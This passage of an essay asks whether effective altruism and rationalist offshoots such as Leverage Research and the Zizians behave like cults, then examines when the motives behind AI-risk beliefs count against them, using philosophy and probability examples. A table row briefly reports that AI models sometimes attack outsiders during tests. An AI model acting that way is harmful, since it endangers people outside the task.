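In September 2026, critics used the word "cult" for people on opposite sides of the dispute over AI. The memo that reached the White House called effective altruism "cultish", and the Reason podcast episode *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026) discussed the charge. The same month, Nathalie Maréchal, writing for Tech Policy Press, applied the word to billionaires who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. The word is more useful as a description of how a group treats its members. By that standard, EA as a whole isn't a cult, but a few small groups with roots in the rationalist community came much closer, and one of them has links to six violent deaths.

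### How a cult treats its members

Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word "cult" and prefer "new religious movement", because "cult" had come to mean any small religion that people disliked. It also implied that members had lost their free will. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested that idea on the Unification Church, whose members outsiders call Moonies. She found that about 90% of people who attended its workshops in Britain never joined, and that most who did join left within two years.

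Some groups do harm their members, though, and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote the best-known description of how. He interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China, and in 1961 he listed eight features of a group that tries to control everything its members think. A group can have each feature to a greater or lesser degree.

| Lifton's feature | What it means | Closest thing in EA |
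|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and say | Little; members read and publish criticism |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or providential | None |
| Demand for purity | Members must be perfect, and feel guilty when they fail | Some members' guilt about spending or resting |
| Confession | Members must confess their faults to the group | Little; some organisations publish lists of their mistakes |
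| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine | Little; members dispute most of it |
| Loaded language | Stock phrases take the place of thought | Plenty of jargon, as in most professions |
| Doctrine over person | Members must trust the doctrine over their own experience | Some members overrule strong feelings with calculations |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who deserves to live | None; EA counts everyone equally |

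An outsider can check for most of the harm cults do by asking whether a group controls what its members learn, cuts them off from other people, punishes doubt and makes leaving hard. A group can do these things without being religious. The Sullivanians were a secular psychotherapy community in New York that lasted until 1991, and their therapists told patients to break with their parents and decided who could have children. A parish church has scripture, ritual and a prophet, but its members can leave by no longer attending. So even if EA is a quasi-religion, it may or may not be a cult.

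People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, guesses that they have five to ten traits in mind and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four of them. His examples include two traits that the campaign to abolish slavery also had: strong beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society, which he thinks rationalists obviously have, and a charismatic leader whom people look to for wisdom.

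### Torres and Maréchal

In December 2025 Émile Torres argued at length that EA is a cult, in an article called "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why". Torres (2026) repeated the charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, mostly with evidence about money and honesty. Effective altruists praised Sam Bankman-Fried's modest life while he lived in a $35 million penthouse. William MacAskill spoke on television about giving away half his income, but according to Torres he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. The umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a manor house near Oxford for $18.5 million. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists.

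Of these criticisms, the one about the manor house bears most directly on whether EA is a cult. Keeping members ignorant is a form of control, and Torres says most members learned of the purchase only from a tweet by Torres. But members then argued about the purchase on EA's own forum, and the organisation put the house up for sale in 2024. A group that really controlled information would have stopped its members from reading Torres.

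The comparison with televangelists is weaker, because televangelists live on their followers' donations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a billionaire, paid for the manor, and members who pledge 10% of their income choose which charities get it. If Torres's facts are right, some leaders were hypocrites, but they weren't exploiting ordinary members. Similarly, the victims of the FTX fraud were mainly its customers.

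Ari Schulman's essay in The New Atlantis deals more directly with how members are treated. Schulman cites *Time*'s 2023 report of sexual harassment and abuse, along with the movement's group houses and its leaders' privileges, and finds it hard not to think "cult". Harassment also happens in many companies that nobody calls cults. Still, people whose colleagues, housemates and friends are all the same people will find it harder to complain, and some people in EA are in that position.

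Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses "the cult of AI" differently, to mean a belief system in which all-knowing machines will solve humanity's problems, may deserve the same moral concern as people, and will merge with uploaded human minds. She used to think these ideas too outlandish to argue with, but changed her mind in 2025 because people who hold them had gained power. Her main example is Elon Musk. She thinks the aim is a world in which most people are superfluous and a few rich men rule.

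Musk is not cut off from outsiders, and nobody could punish him much for changing his mind. Maréchal complains that powerful people are making decisions for everyone else based on strange beliefs. That could be true, and very serious, without any cult in Lifton's sense. "Oligarchy", which she also uses, would be a clearer term for it.

### Whether members can doubt and leave

EA has paid people to criticise it, whereas the Church of Scientology became known for suing its critics. *The Happiness Maximizer*, an outsider's essay on EA's forum, was an entry in a contest for the best critiques of the movement. Its author admits that the $20,000 on offer may have been a stronger motive than any moral dilemma.

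A prize for criticism doesn't prove that criticism is safe, because outsiders can enter with nothing to lose, while a junior researcher whose salary comes from an EA funder has something at stake. In 2021, existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that some people had tried to stop them from publishing a paper critical of the field, partly out of fear that it would displease funders. Such pressure is milder than what Lifton described, and the paper was published anyway, but a contest can't remove it. Researchers could measure it by comparing the later grants and jobs of insiders who published criticism with those of similar insiders who didn't.

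Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of showing newcomers global poverty first and AI later. It quotes a 2012 message in which MacAskill wrote that people who start thinking about EA often end up putting existential risk at or near the top, and that, if one takes the arguments seriously, fighting poverty does far less good. But MacAskill wrote this on LessWrong, where anybody could read it, whereas Scientologists learn parts of their church's cosmology only after years of paid courses. A student who joins after a talk about malaria nets may still feel misled, and organisers could easily avoid this by mentioning AI in the talk.

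A donor can leave EA by cancelling a monthly payment. EA has no rule like that of Jehovah's Witnesses, who are expected to shun most relatives whom the congregation has expelled, and the disillusioned members Helen Toner described mostly drifted away without conflict. But someone who works for an EA organisation and lives with other members can lose a job, a home and most of their friends at once by leaving. Barker found that Moonies also left in large numbers, so the number who leave is not a reliable test of whether a group is a cult. What happens to people after they leave is more informative. Torres has reported threats from anonymous accounts, which would count seriously against the movement if members sent them.

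### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Some people in the smaller groups around the wider movement were harmed despite its openness. The fullest account of these groups is Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people connected to such groups, several of whom were Brennan's friends or former partners. Because of those ties, they answered unusually frankly, but the ties may also have made the account more sympathetic. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody.

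Leverage Research, in the San Francisco Bay Area, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers charted one another's beliefs and goals in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They also practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to be truthful and then said what they believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

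Some researchers at Leverage came to think that mental processes could pass from one mind to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult literally. Deciding who would pick up groceries could require working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

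Leverage's researchers lived together and dated one another, and Leverage provided their meals, transport and therapy and handled their mail. Some felt helpless when they left. Research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the rest. This amounts to isolation, control of information and difficulty leaving. But Brennan's interviewees said there was no single villain. In the worst groups, a trainer who broke someone down in a session might be having panic attacks because of her own sessions.

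Leverage had ties to EA. *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, a post on the EA Forum, says Leverage organised the first EA Summit in 2013 and took over the Centre for Effective Altruism five years later, when someone from Leverage became the centre's chief executive. Readers have disputed the claim of a takeover. Even without one, Leverage was close enough to the movement's centre that effective altruists can't dismiss it as unrelated to them, though most of them never took part in a debugging session.

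Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did depend on one man. He taught his followers that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and he dissected the choices of any outsider they admired. One former member told Brennan that this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others what they thought and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

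### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after Ziz, the name their central figure blogged under. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, several of them attacked their landlord in Vallejo, California, with knives and a sword. He survived and shot one of them dead. Weeks later, another Zizian's parents were killed at home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, the landlord was stabbed to death before he could testify. A few days later, a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian died in a gunfight in Vermont. Prosecutors charged several people over these events.

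The group's treatment of its members is hard to judge because Brennan could find no former members to ask. People who joined tended to disappear from the internet for months. But the journalist Ian Leslie writes in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that the man accused of killing the landlord had never met Ziz and had only read the blog.

Leslie also says that most rationalists are appalled by the group. They had fallen out with it long before the killings. In 2019 police arrested four people, including Ziz, at a protest outside a Center for Applied Rationality event. The protesters accused the center of serious wrongdoing.

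### Ideas, isolation or recruits

Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the ideas of abusive groups for the harm, whereas scholars often treat such beliefs as an excuse for control that is achieved through threats, exhaustion and isolation. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) in which one should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever follows from their beliefs. That is harmless if the beliefs are right or the person is cautious, but someone who thinks humanity is about to die out may conclude that almost anything is justified. One interviewee complained that an appeal to dead babies "justifies an awful lot".

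Ideas can't be the whole explanation, since thousands of people have read the same blog posts without doing any harm. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, and some had families who had cut them off for being transgender. They had more reason to join a group that promised to fix them, and nowhere to go if it mistreated them. But Mike Blume was also depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. His housemates helped him learn to program, and he now has a job and gives to charity.

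The most useful comparison is within Leverage, where people shared a theory, a home and an employer but had very different experiences. Those who worked on external projects, such as starting a cryptocurrency, mostly stayed well, while those who spent their days examining one another's minds did not. People building a cryptocurrency can tell whether it works, but people in a ten-hour conversation about who resents whom have no similar check on their conclusions. Troubled people may have preferred the psychology groups to begin with, but the comparison still suggests that the same ideas and the same sort of recruits lead to much less harm when a group has a practical task and its members regularly talk to people outside it.

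How common this is depends on whom one counts. Suppose Brennan's half-dozen groups had 40 members each, which is probably too many. Those 240 people would be about 1% of a movement of 20,000. If only 2,000 rationalists were closely involved in the Bay Area community, they would be 12% of it, which would be alarming. Nobody has good figures for either number. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. To test this, researchers would have to count abusive groups among comparable people in the same city, such as yoga teachers or start-up founders.

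### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man from Texas faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. Prosecutors allege that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, had written against AI companies, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment.

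He may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and even two attackers would be a tiny part of any movement.

Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that the AI risk movement had all the marks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult", and anyone who agreed could see the attack as confirmation. AI safety advocates condemned the attack, but this is weak evidence either way, because a movement that privately approved would probably have condemned it too. What prominent members had said beforehand is more informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international agreement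 on AI. He was calling for states to use force, and he has rejected violence by individuals. But a reader who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might think individual violence is justified too, which is why Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about things one shouldn't do even with a very good argument for doing them.

One attack shows that a person who fears or hates AI companies can turn violent, but not that the movement makes people violent, or even that the attacker belonged to it. Americans commit roughly five killings a year for every 100,000 people, so a group of 20,000 would commit about ten in a decade at that rate. Effective altruists are far better educated than average and many live in Europe, so one would expect fewer killings from them, but a single attack is too little evidence to tell whether they are more dangerous than similar people. Several attacks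 by people who didn't know one another but gave the same reasons would be much stronger evidence. Opponents of abortion have killed at least 11 people in the United States since 1993. Most opponents of abortion are peaceful, but after that many deaths it is reasonable to think that the belief sometimes contributes to the violence.

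## Whether the origin of a belief can count against it

If most people who fear AI do so because the fear gives them a purpose, a clear conscience or the respect of their friends, as critics claim, that is a good reason to trust their word less. But it doesn't weaken their arguments, and it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for over a century about when the reasons people hold a belief count against it, mostly in connection with belief in God, and they have worked out the conditions fairly precisely.

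### Freud, James and Lewis

Sigmund Freud is probably the best-known writer to explain religion by the needs it meets. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he traced belief in a protective God to a child's wish for a protective father. He called such beliefs illusions, meaning that a wish plays a large part in producing them, but he allowed that an illusion could be true. A poor girl who expects a prince to marry her has an illusion, but Freud pointed out that this has occasionally happened. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was also an illusion, and it was false. Aristotle's belief that vermin come from dung was an error rather than an illusion, because no wish lay behind it.

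Freud still thought the wish was a reason for suspicion. He wrote that it would be very nice if there were a God and a life after death, but odd that this is just what we would wish for. This suspicion is harder to apply to AI risk, since hardly anyone wants machines to kill everybody. A critic has to argue that people want something else, such as to feel important, and get it by believing in the danger.

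William James had already attacked a cruder kind of explanation, which he called "medical materialism", in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). Its proponents attributed Saint Paul's vision to epilepsy, and the spiritual discontent of George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, to a disordered colon. James was willing to suppose that such diagnoses were right, but he objected that every state of mind depends on the body, so if we knew enough we could trace an atheist's convictions to the liver as well as a Methodist's. He thought people explained beliefs this way only when they already disliked them. He added that nobody in the natural sciences tries to refute a theory by showing that its author is neurotic.

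In 1941 C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining his error instead of refuting him. In Lewis's story, quoted by Worldview Bulletin, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy realises that he doesn't need to refute an opponent. In the extract that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that the only way to find out whether a sum is right is to work through it yourself, and that you can look for a psychological cause once you have found it to be wrong.

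Lewis and James describe what is usually called the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe it as confusing how someone came upon an idea with what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a very bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

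Several of the attacks on effective altruism in September 2026, such as the memo about an "AI-doom pipeline", fit Lewis's description.

### When a cause does undermine a belief

Lewis's advice works well for sums because they are easy to check. Most people can't check a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet, so they have to rely partly on the forecasters, and then it matters how the forecasters reached their view.

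Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out when the origin of a belief counts against it. He discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject the ideas for that reason alone. But someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin is clearly not justified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such processes "off track". Most are less random than a coin toss. For instance, a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did isn't a good judge of what he has done.

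A debunking argument says that a belief loses support because what caused it has nothing to do with whether it is true. In Kahane's version it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. The epistemic premise: that process is off track.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

A critic of AI safety might argue that people believe AI could destroy humanity because they need meaning, and that they would believe it whether or not AI was dangerous. The need almost certainly doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, since people don't become lonelier when AI systems become more dangerous. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the need explains the belief.

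Kahane's standard is demanding, because an off-track process undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that does respond to the truth. If Albert Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this casts no doubt on relativity. Marx's illness might only have drawn his attention to something he then found good reasons to believe. A need for meaning probably works in much the same way. Someone who lacks a purpose could find one in fighting poverty or in a church, so the need may explain why they looked for a cause, but not why they chose AI. They may have chosen it because of an argument, or because their new friends already believed in the danger.

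A person can also adopt a belief for poor reasons and later find better ones. Suppose a lonely student joins an AI safety group, takes its views on trust, and still holds them ten years later because of research she has read since. Her loneliness no longer explains her belief. But if loneliness determined which research she read and how generously she judged it, she has only rationalised what she already thought, though the two cases may feel the same to her.

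Even a completely successful debunking argument shows only that a person isn't justified in believing something, not that the belief is false. If someone believes it will rain tomorrow because of a coin toss, it may still rain, and other people can check the forecast to see how likely that is.

Debunking arguments are strongest against beliefs that rest on intuition, because there are few other reasons to support them. The longtermist premise that people born in a thousand years count as much as people alive today rests partly on intuition, so it is more vulnerable than the claim that bed nets prevent malaria, which researchers have tested in trials. Peter Singer himself uses debunking arguments, for example against the intuition that pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people is worse than saving them by switching a train to a track where it will kill one person. Following the psychologist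 Joshua Greene, Singer argues that humans evolved a horror of killing at close quarters but have not had time to evolve one of killing with railway switches. He concludes that the difference between pushing and switching has no moral significance.

Anyone who accepts Singer's argument can't also dismiss every argument about the origins of effective altruists' beliefs. Kahane objects that evolution shaped our other values too, so if arguments like Singer's work at all, we will have to revise far more of our moral views than Singer intends.

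### Oxford, Harvard and a puppy

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers who studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and it disturbed him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

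White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that learning what caused a belief adds very little reason to doubt it. He points out that he would not know that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, but this is no reason to doubt the date. White thinks the only thing that should worry Cohen is that intelligent people disagree with him. In his view, a dispute gives the same reason for doubt whether opinions are scattered at random or follow people's backgrounds or interests.

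Worsnip disagrees in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*. If opinions are scattered at random, disagreement shows at most that one side has reasoned badly, but if they closely match people's interests, people on both sides have probably reasoned badly. The origin of White's knowledge of Hume's birthday doesn't undermine it, because studying philosophy doesn't make people careless about dates.

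Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, also thinks that such causes matter when they are evidence of a mistake, and illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that your grandmother needs a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half of the participants saw hidden images that made the data look convincing, and they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy obviously works, so you must have seen the ordinary video. There is a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should be less confident.

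Under Vavova's rule, you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which you would need independent proof that you are reliable before you could believe anything. Nobody could meet that requirement, because we have to rely on some of our beliefs to check the others.

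Suppose twin sisters go to different universities. Alice makes friends in an AI safety group and comes to believe that AI may kill everyone, while Beth makes friends among AI entrepreneurs and comes to believe that the danger is a myth. When they compare their views, each has reason to think her friends influenced her, and neither can reply that she was lucky to meet the people who were right. Both should therefore become less sure. But if only one sister has spent two years testing AI models, she has an independent reason to trust herself more.

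Many members of these movements are probably in a less clear position than the twins. They know that friends, or a wish to do something important, influenced them, but not how much. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such cases gray, because the discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Someone in that position can at least reexamine the evidence.

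Worsnip warns that taking a fresh look may not help much. People can't usually believe something merely because they want to. Instead, they look for evidence for the view they prefer, give it too much weight and explain away the rest, and this feels to them like following the evidence. One of Worsnip's examples is a billionaire who sincerely concludes, with sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. If he goes over his arguments again, the same bias will affect how he judges them. Worsnip concludes that questioning someone's motives is not a fallacy, and that if critics had to refute every argument first, they would often be unable to challenge clever people with convenient beliefs.

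This is a good reply to Lewis about how confident the billionaire should be, but it doesn't settle whether income tax is theft. It also leaves him a better option than going over his arguments alone, which is to go over them with somebody who has the opposite interest. Alice and Beth could do the same.

### What a believer's word is worth

Probabilities make it easier to see how much a motive can matter. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some claim about the dangers of AI is true, and then someone tells you that it is. You can't check their reasons, so you have only their word. If there is an 80% chance that they would say this if the claim were true, and a 20% chance if it were false, they are four times as likely to say it if it is true as if it is false.

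If 100 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, a believer of this kind would assert 80 of them and 180 of the 900 false ones. Of the 260 claims asserted, 80 are true, or about 31%. Hearing the believer assert the claim is therefore a reason to raise your estimate that it is true from 10% to about 31%.

Suppose next that half of believers would make the claim regardless of the evidence, because saying it gives them purpose or standing, and you don't know which half your informant belongs to. The chance of hearing the claim from them is now 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

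| Believers who would say it regardless | True claims asserted, out of 100 | False claims asserted, out of 900 | Chance that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Half | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If every believer would make the claim whether or not it was true, their testimony is not evidence for it, and your estimate returns to 10%. A motive can make a person's testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke.

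This explains why both critics and members can feel they have won the argument. Someone who had trusted believers completely, and so had reached 31%, should drop to 14% on learning that half of them would have said it anyway. The critic has given that person a real reason to worry less. But a critic who then says there is nothing to worry about has gone below 10%, and the believers' motives don't support that.

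Someone's word can push the estimate below 10% only if they are more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. This does happen. On 7 November 2022, four days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that "Assets are fine." A sound exchange seldom needs to say this, so customers might reasonably have become more worried when they read it. *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* discusses the related problem of "unwelcome epistemic company", discovering that an unreliable or morally repellent person agrees with you. By the same arithmetic, agreement from someone who is merely unreliable is not evidence either way. It counts against a belief only if that person tends to be wrong more often than chance. Bankman-Fried's support for longtermism is therefore little reason to reject it.

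Motives can also make testimony stronger. Suppose an employee would lose her job for saying that her company's AI is dangerous. She might say so 40% of the time if the AI is dangerous, but only 5% of the time if it is not. Her warning would then be eight times as likely if the AI is dangerous, and would raise the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 47%. She would stay silent more often than the believer in the first example, but people should take her more seriously when she speaks.

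These figures are for one speaker. If a hundred believers all read the same few books and want the approval of the same friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of a hundred independent witnesses. No one knows what share of the people who warn about AI would do so regardless of the evidence, so the calculation can't be used to determine how worried to be. It shows only which way a motive should move an estimate and where that movement should stop.

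### Motives that select the arguments

Most people who warn about AI give arguments instead of relying only on their word, and an argument is no weaker because the person making it is vain or lonely. But even a reader who checks every argument carefully can be misled, because motives influence which arguments people make, fund and publish.

Suppose that ten teams each test whether AI systems behave dangerously. Each test has a 70% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Five results are alarming and five are reassuring, so they cancel out, and someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should still think so. But if only the five alarming results reach the public, a reader who believes that those were the only tests will multiply the odds by 7/3 five times, or by about 69 in total, and end up at 88%. A reader who sees only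 the five reassuring results, and makes the same assumption, will end up at about 0.2%. Every result is genuine, so neither reader could discover the problem by looking for errors in the papers.

Motives matter more for some kinds of argument than for others. The economist John Q (2023), in *In defence of effective altruism*, says that it is a mistake to judge an idea by the worst people who hold it, as critics do when they reject effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried. But he makes an exception for people who present factual evidence, because they may be giving only the facts that suit them. A list of alarming experiments needs this check, but Singer's argument about the drowning child does not, because all its premises are on the page.

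Motives also affect who ends up in a group. Kahane gives an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give you whatever pleasant experiences you wanted. Most philosophers think this thought experiment shows that pleasure isn't all that matters in life. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of those go on to graduate school, so professors' agreement partly reflects who stayed in philosophy. Similarly, suppose that 1,000 students hear the case for working on AI safety, 100 find it convincing, and 20 of those take jobs in the field. All 20 will accept the argument, even though 90% of the students who heard it did not. The same can happen at a company racing to build AI, because people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to apply.

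This makes it harder for outsiders to rely on experts. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander says he found one crank history after another convincing, so he accepts what professors of archaeology believe instead. That is sensible for ancient history, but experts on AI risk disagree with one another, and many chose their field partly because of what they already thought about the danger.

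Worries about funding can also discourage people from publishing criticism. Cremer and Kemp published their criticism of existential risk research despite such worries, but nobody knows how many others decided not to write theirs.

Readers can partly correct for selection by finding out how many tests researchers ran, especially if the tests were announced in advance. In the example of the ten teams, someone who knows that every team with an alarming result publishes can infer that the five teams that did not publish found nothing alarming, and will return to 10%. Readers can also look for the best work by people with the opposite motive.

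Selection can also count against a claim. A group that badly wants to find evidence, and has had years and plenty of money to look for it, would be expected to present the strongest evidence it has. If that evidence is weak, the claim is less likely than it seemed before the search. A critic using this argument against AI safety has to read the evidence and show that it is weak, as Lewis would have wanted.

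### The critics' own motives

Critics have needs and interests too. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay in *The Economist*, Farrell describes the quarrel over AI as a schism between a sect terrified of godlike machines and one that worships progress. Both grew out of Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity. Farrell too reads Marc Andreessen's manifesto as a creed, and counts 113 uses of "we believe". Andreessen's list of patron saints begins with a founder of effective accelerationism, a self-described "meta-religion" that aims to speed up technology.

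Farrell, a political scientist, mainly complains that the quarrel over AI takes attention away from practical questions, and doesn't use these resemblances to decide who is right. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Farrell writes, the main event was about existential risk and AI's promise, while other subjects went to a sideshow called the "AI Fringe". This is also a kind of selection, because people with strong motives on both sides can decide what everyone else discusses.

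Farrell remarked that Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught and wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. One reader objected, correctly, that neither fact shows that Yudkowsky's ideas are wrong. The lack of formal training, unlike the fan fiction, does matter a little to anyone who is taking Yudkowsky's word for something technical.

Other critics have more ordinary interests. Investors in AI companies stand to lose money if governments slow development. Researchers who study the present harms of AI compete with AI safety for grants and public attention. Former members who gave up a job and friends when they left have a reason to believe the movement was mistaken, just as those who stayed have a reason to believe it was right. Magazine writers need readers, and an essay about a doom cult will probably attract more of them than one about uncertain forecasts. Most people would also find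 it comforting to hear that there is no danger.

If everyone is biased, the biases cancel out in a simple case, but not necessarily in others. Suppose a critic says the claim about AI is false, and the critic's word is as informative as the believer's. If half of the people on each side would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the believer's testimony multiplies the odds by 1.5, the critic's divides them by 1.5, and the probability returns to 10%.

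One side may be more biased than the other, though. Vavova imagines that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was boring. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard students were more likely to have followed their teacher blindly, and could worry less about having gone to Oxford. In the debate about AI, one can similarly check how much money people have at stake, whether they have ever lost friends or income over something they said, and whether they changed their forecasts when the evidence changed.

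How much this matters depends on how biased the less biased side is. If half of believers and three-quarters of critics would speak regardless, the estimate rises only from 10% to about 12%. If those proportions are swapped, the estimate falls to about 8%. When both sides have strong motives, working out whose are stronger makes little difference, and examining the arguments is a better use of time. But if all the critics would speak regardless and none of the believers would, the estimate should rise to 31%. Looking for people with hardly any motive is therefore more useful than ranking those with strong ones.

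Even when the biases do cancel, that does not prove the critics right. Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking, which would leave neither with a justified belief. The listener then returns to the estimate they had before hearing either side. Bias on both sides is therefore no reason for someone who started at a 10% chance of disaster to act as if the chance were zero, or for someone who started at one in a million to panic.

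Members of these movements also can't restore their own credibility by pointing out that their critics have motives too. If half of believers would say that AI is dangerous whatever the evidence, their word counts as evidence only to the degree the table shows. Andreessen's shares in AI companies don't change that, because they affect only how far to trust Andreessen.

Researchers could measure the biases on each side. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Researchers could similarly give AI safety workers and accelerationists a report on an invented AI system, with strong evidence of danger in half of the copies and weak evidence in the rest. The share of each group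 that called the system dangerous despite weak evidence of danger, or safe despite strong evidence of it, would be a rough estimate of how many people would have said so whatever the report contained.

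## Which parts of the work depend on trusting the people who do it

A person's hidden motives can mislead only outsiders who take that person's word or see only the evidence that person chose to show. Some of the work of effective altruists and AI safety researchers requires very little trust. For example, anyone can read the trials showing that malaria nets save children. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI require more trust, because nobody can show a sceptic that it is 10% rather than 1%. Criticism of motives is therefore weak against the charity work, and much stronger against the estimates that lead people to prioritise AI over it.

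| Claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Helping more people is better than helping fewer | The whole argument | Whether one shares the values |
| Malaria nets prevent child deaths | Randomised trials and household surveys | Very little |
| Saving a life with nets costs about $4,100 | Most of the calculation | Several inputs, and what other funders would have done |
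| AI models sometimes attack outsiders during tests | Published methods and results | What the behaviour means outside the test |
| AI will replace the best AI researchers by a given year | The outcome, once the year has passed | The forecast until then |
| AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction | The reasoning | Nearly all of the number |

### A principle anyone can examine

The first row does not depend on trusting anyone. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that EA's core claims are independent of the people who hold them. He calls the view behind EA "beneficentrism", which holds that promoting everyone's welfare is deeply important and should be among the central projects of a person's life. Someone can hold this view and still have other projects, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and refuse to harm one person to help others.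 Chappell thinks that whether actual effective altruists behave well is a question for sociology, and that a person deciding how to live only needs to know whether some version of the project is worth pursuing.

Chappell cites the head of Oxfam in Britain, who said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon the children of South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. Readers can judge this argument without knowing anything about Chappell.

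But donors need more than a principle to decide where to give. The Oxfam example starts from figures for the cost of schooling in two countries, and a real donor would have to get those figures from someone. Chappell treats EA's current causes as best guesses that its members could revise, which is fair in a defence of the principle. Critics who think the guesses are bad are still criticising how EA decides where the money goes.

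### Malaria nets

In the 1990s, researchers in several African countries gave insecticide-treated nets to randomly chosen communities and compared them with communities that had none. A 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues combined five such trials, with about 200,000 participants, and found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%. Effective altruism didn't exist when those trials began, so its members' motives can't have influenced the results.

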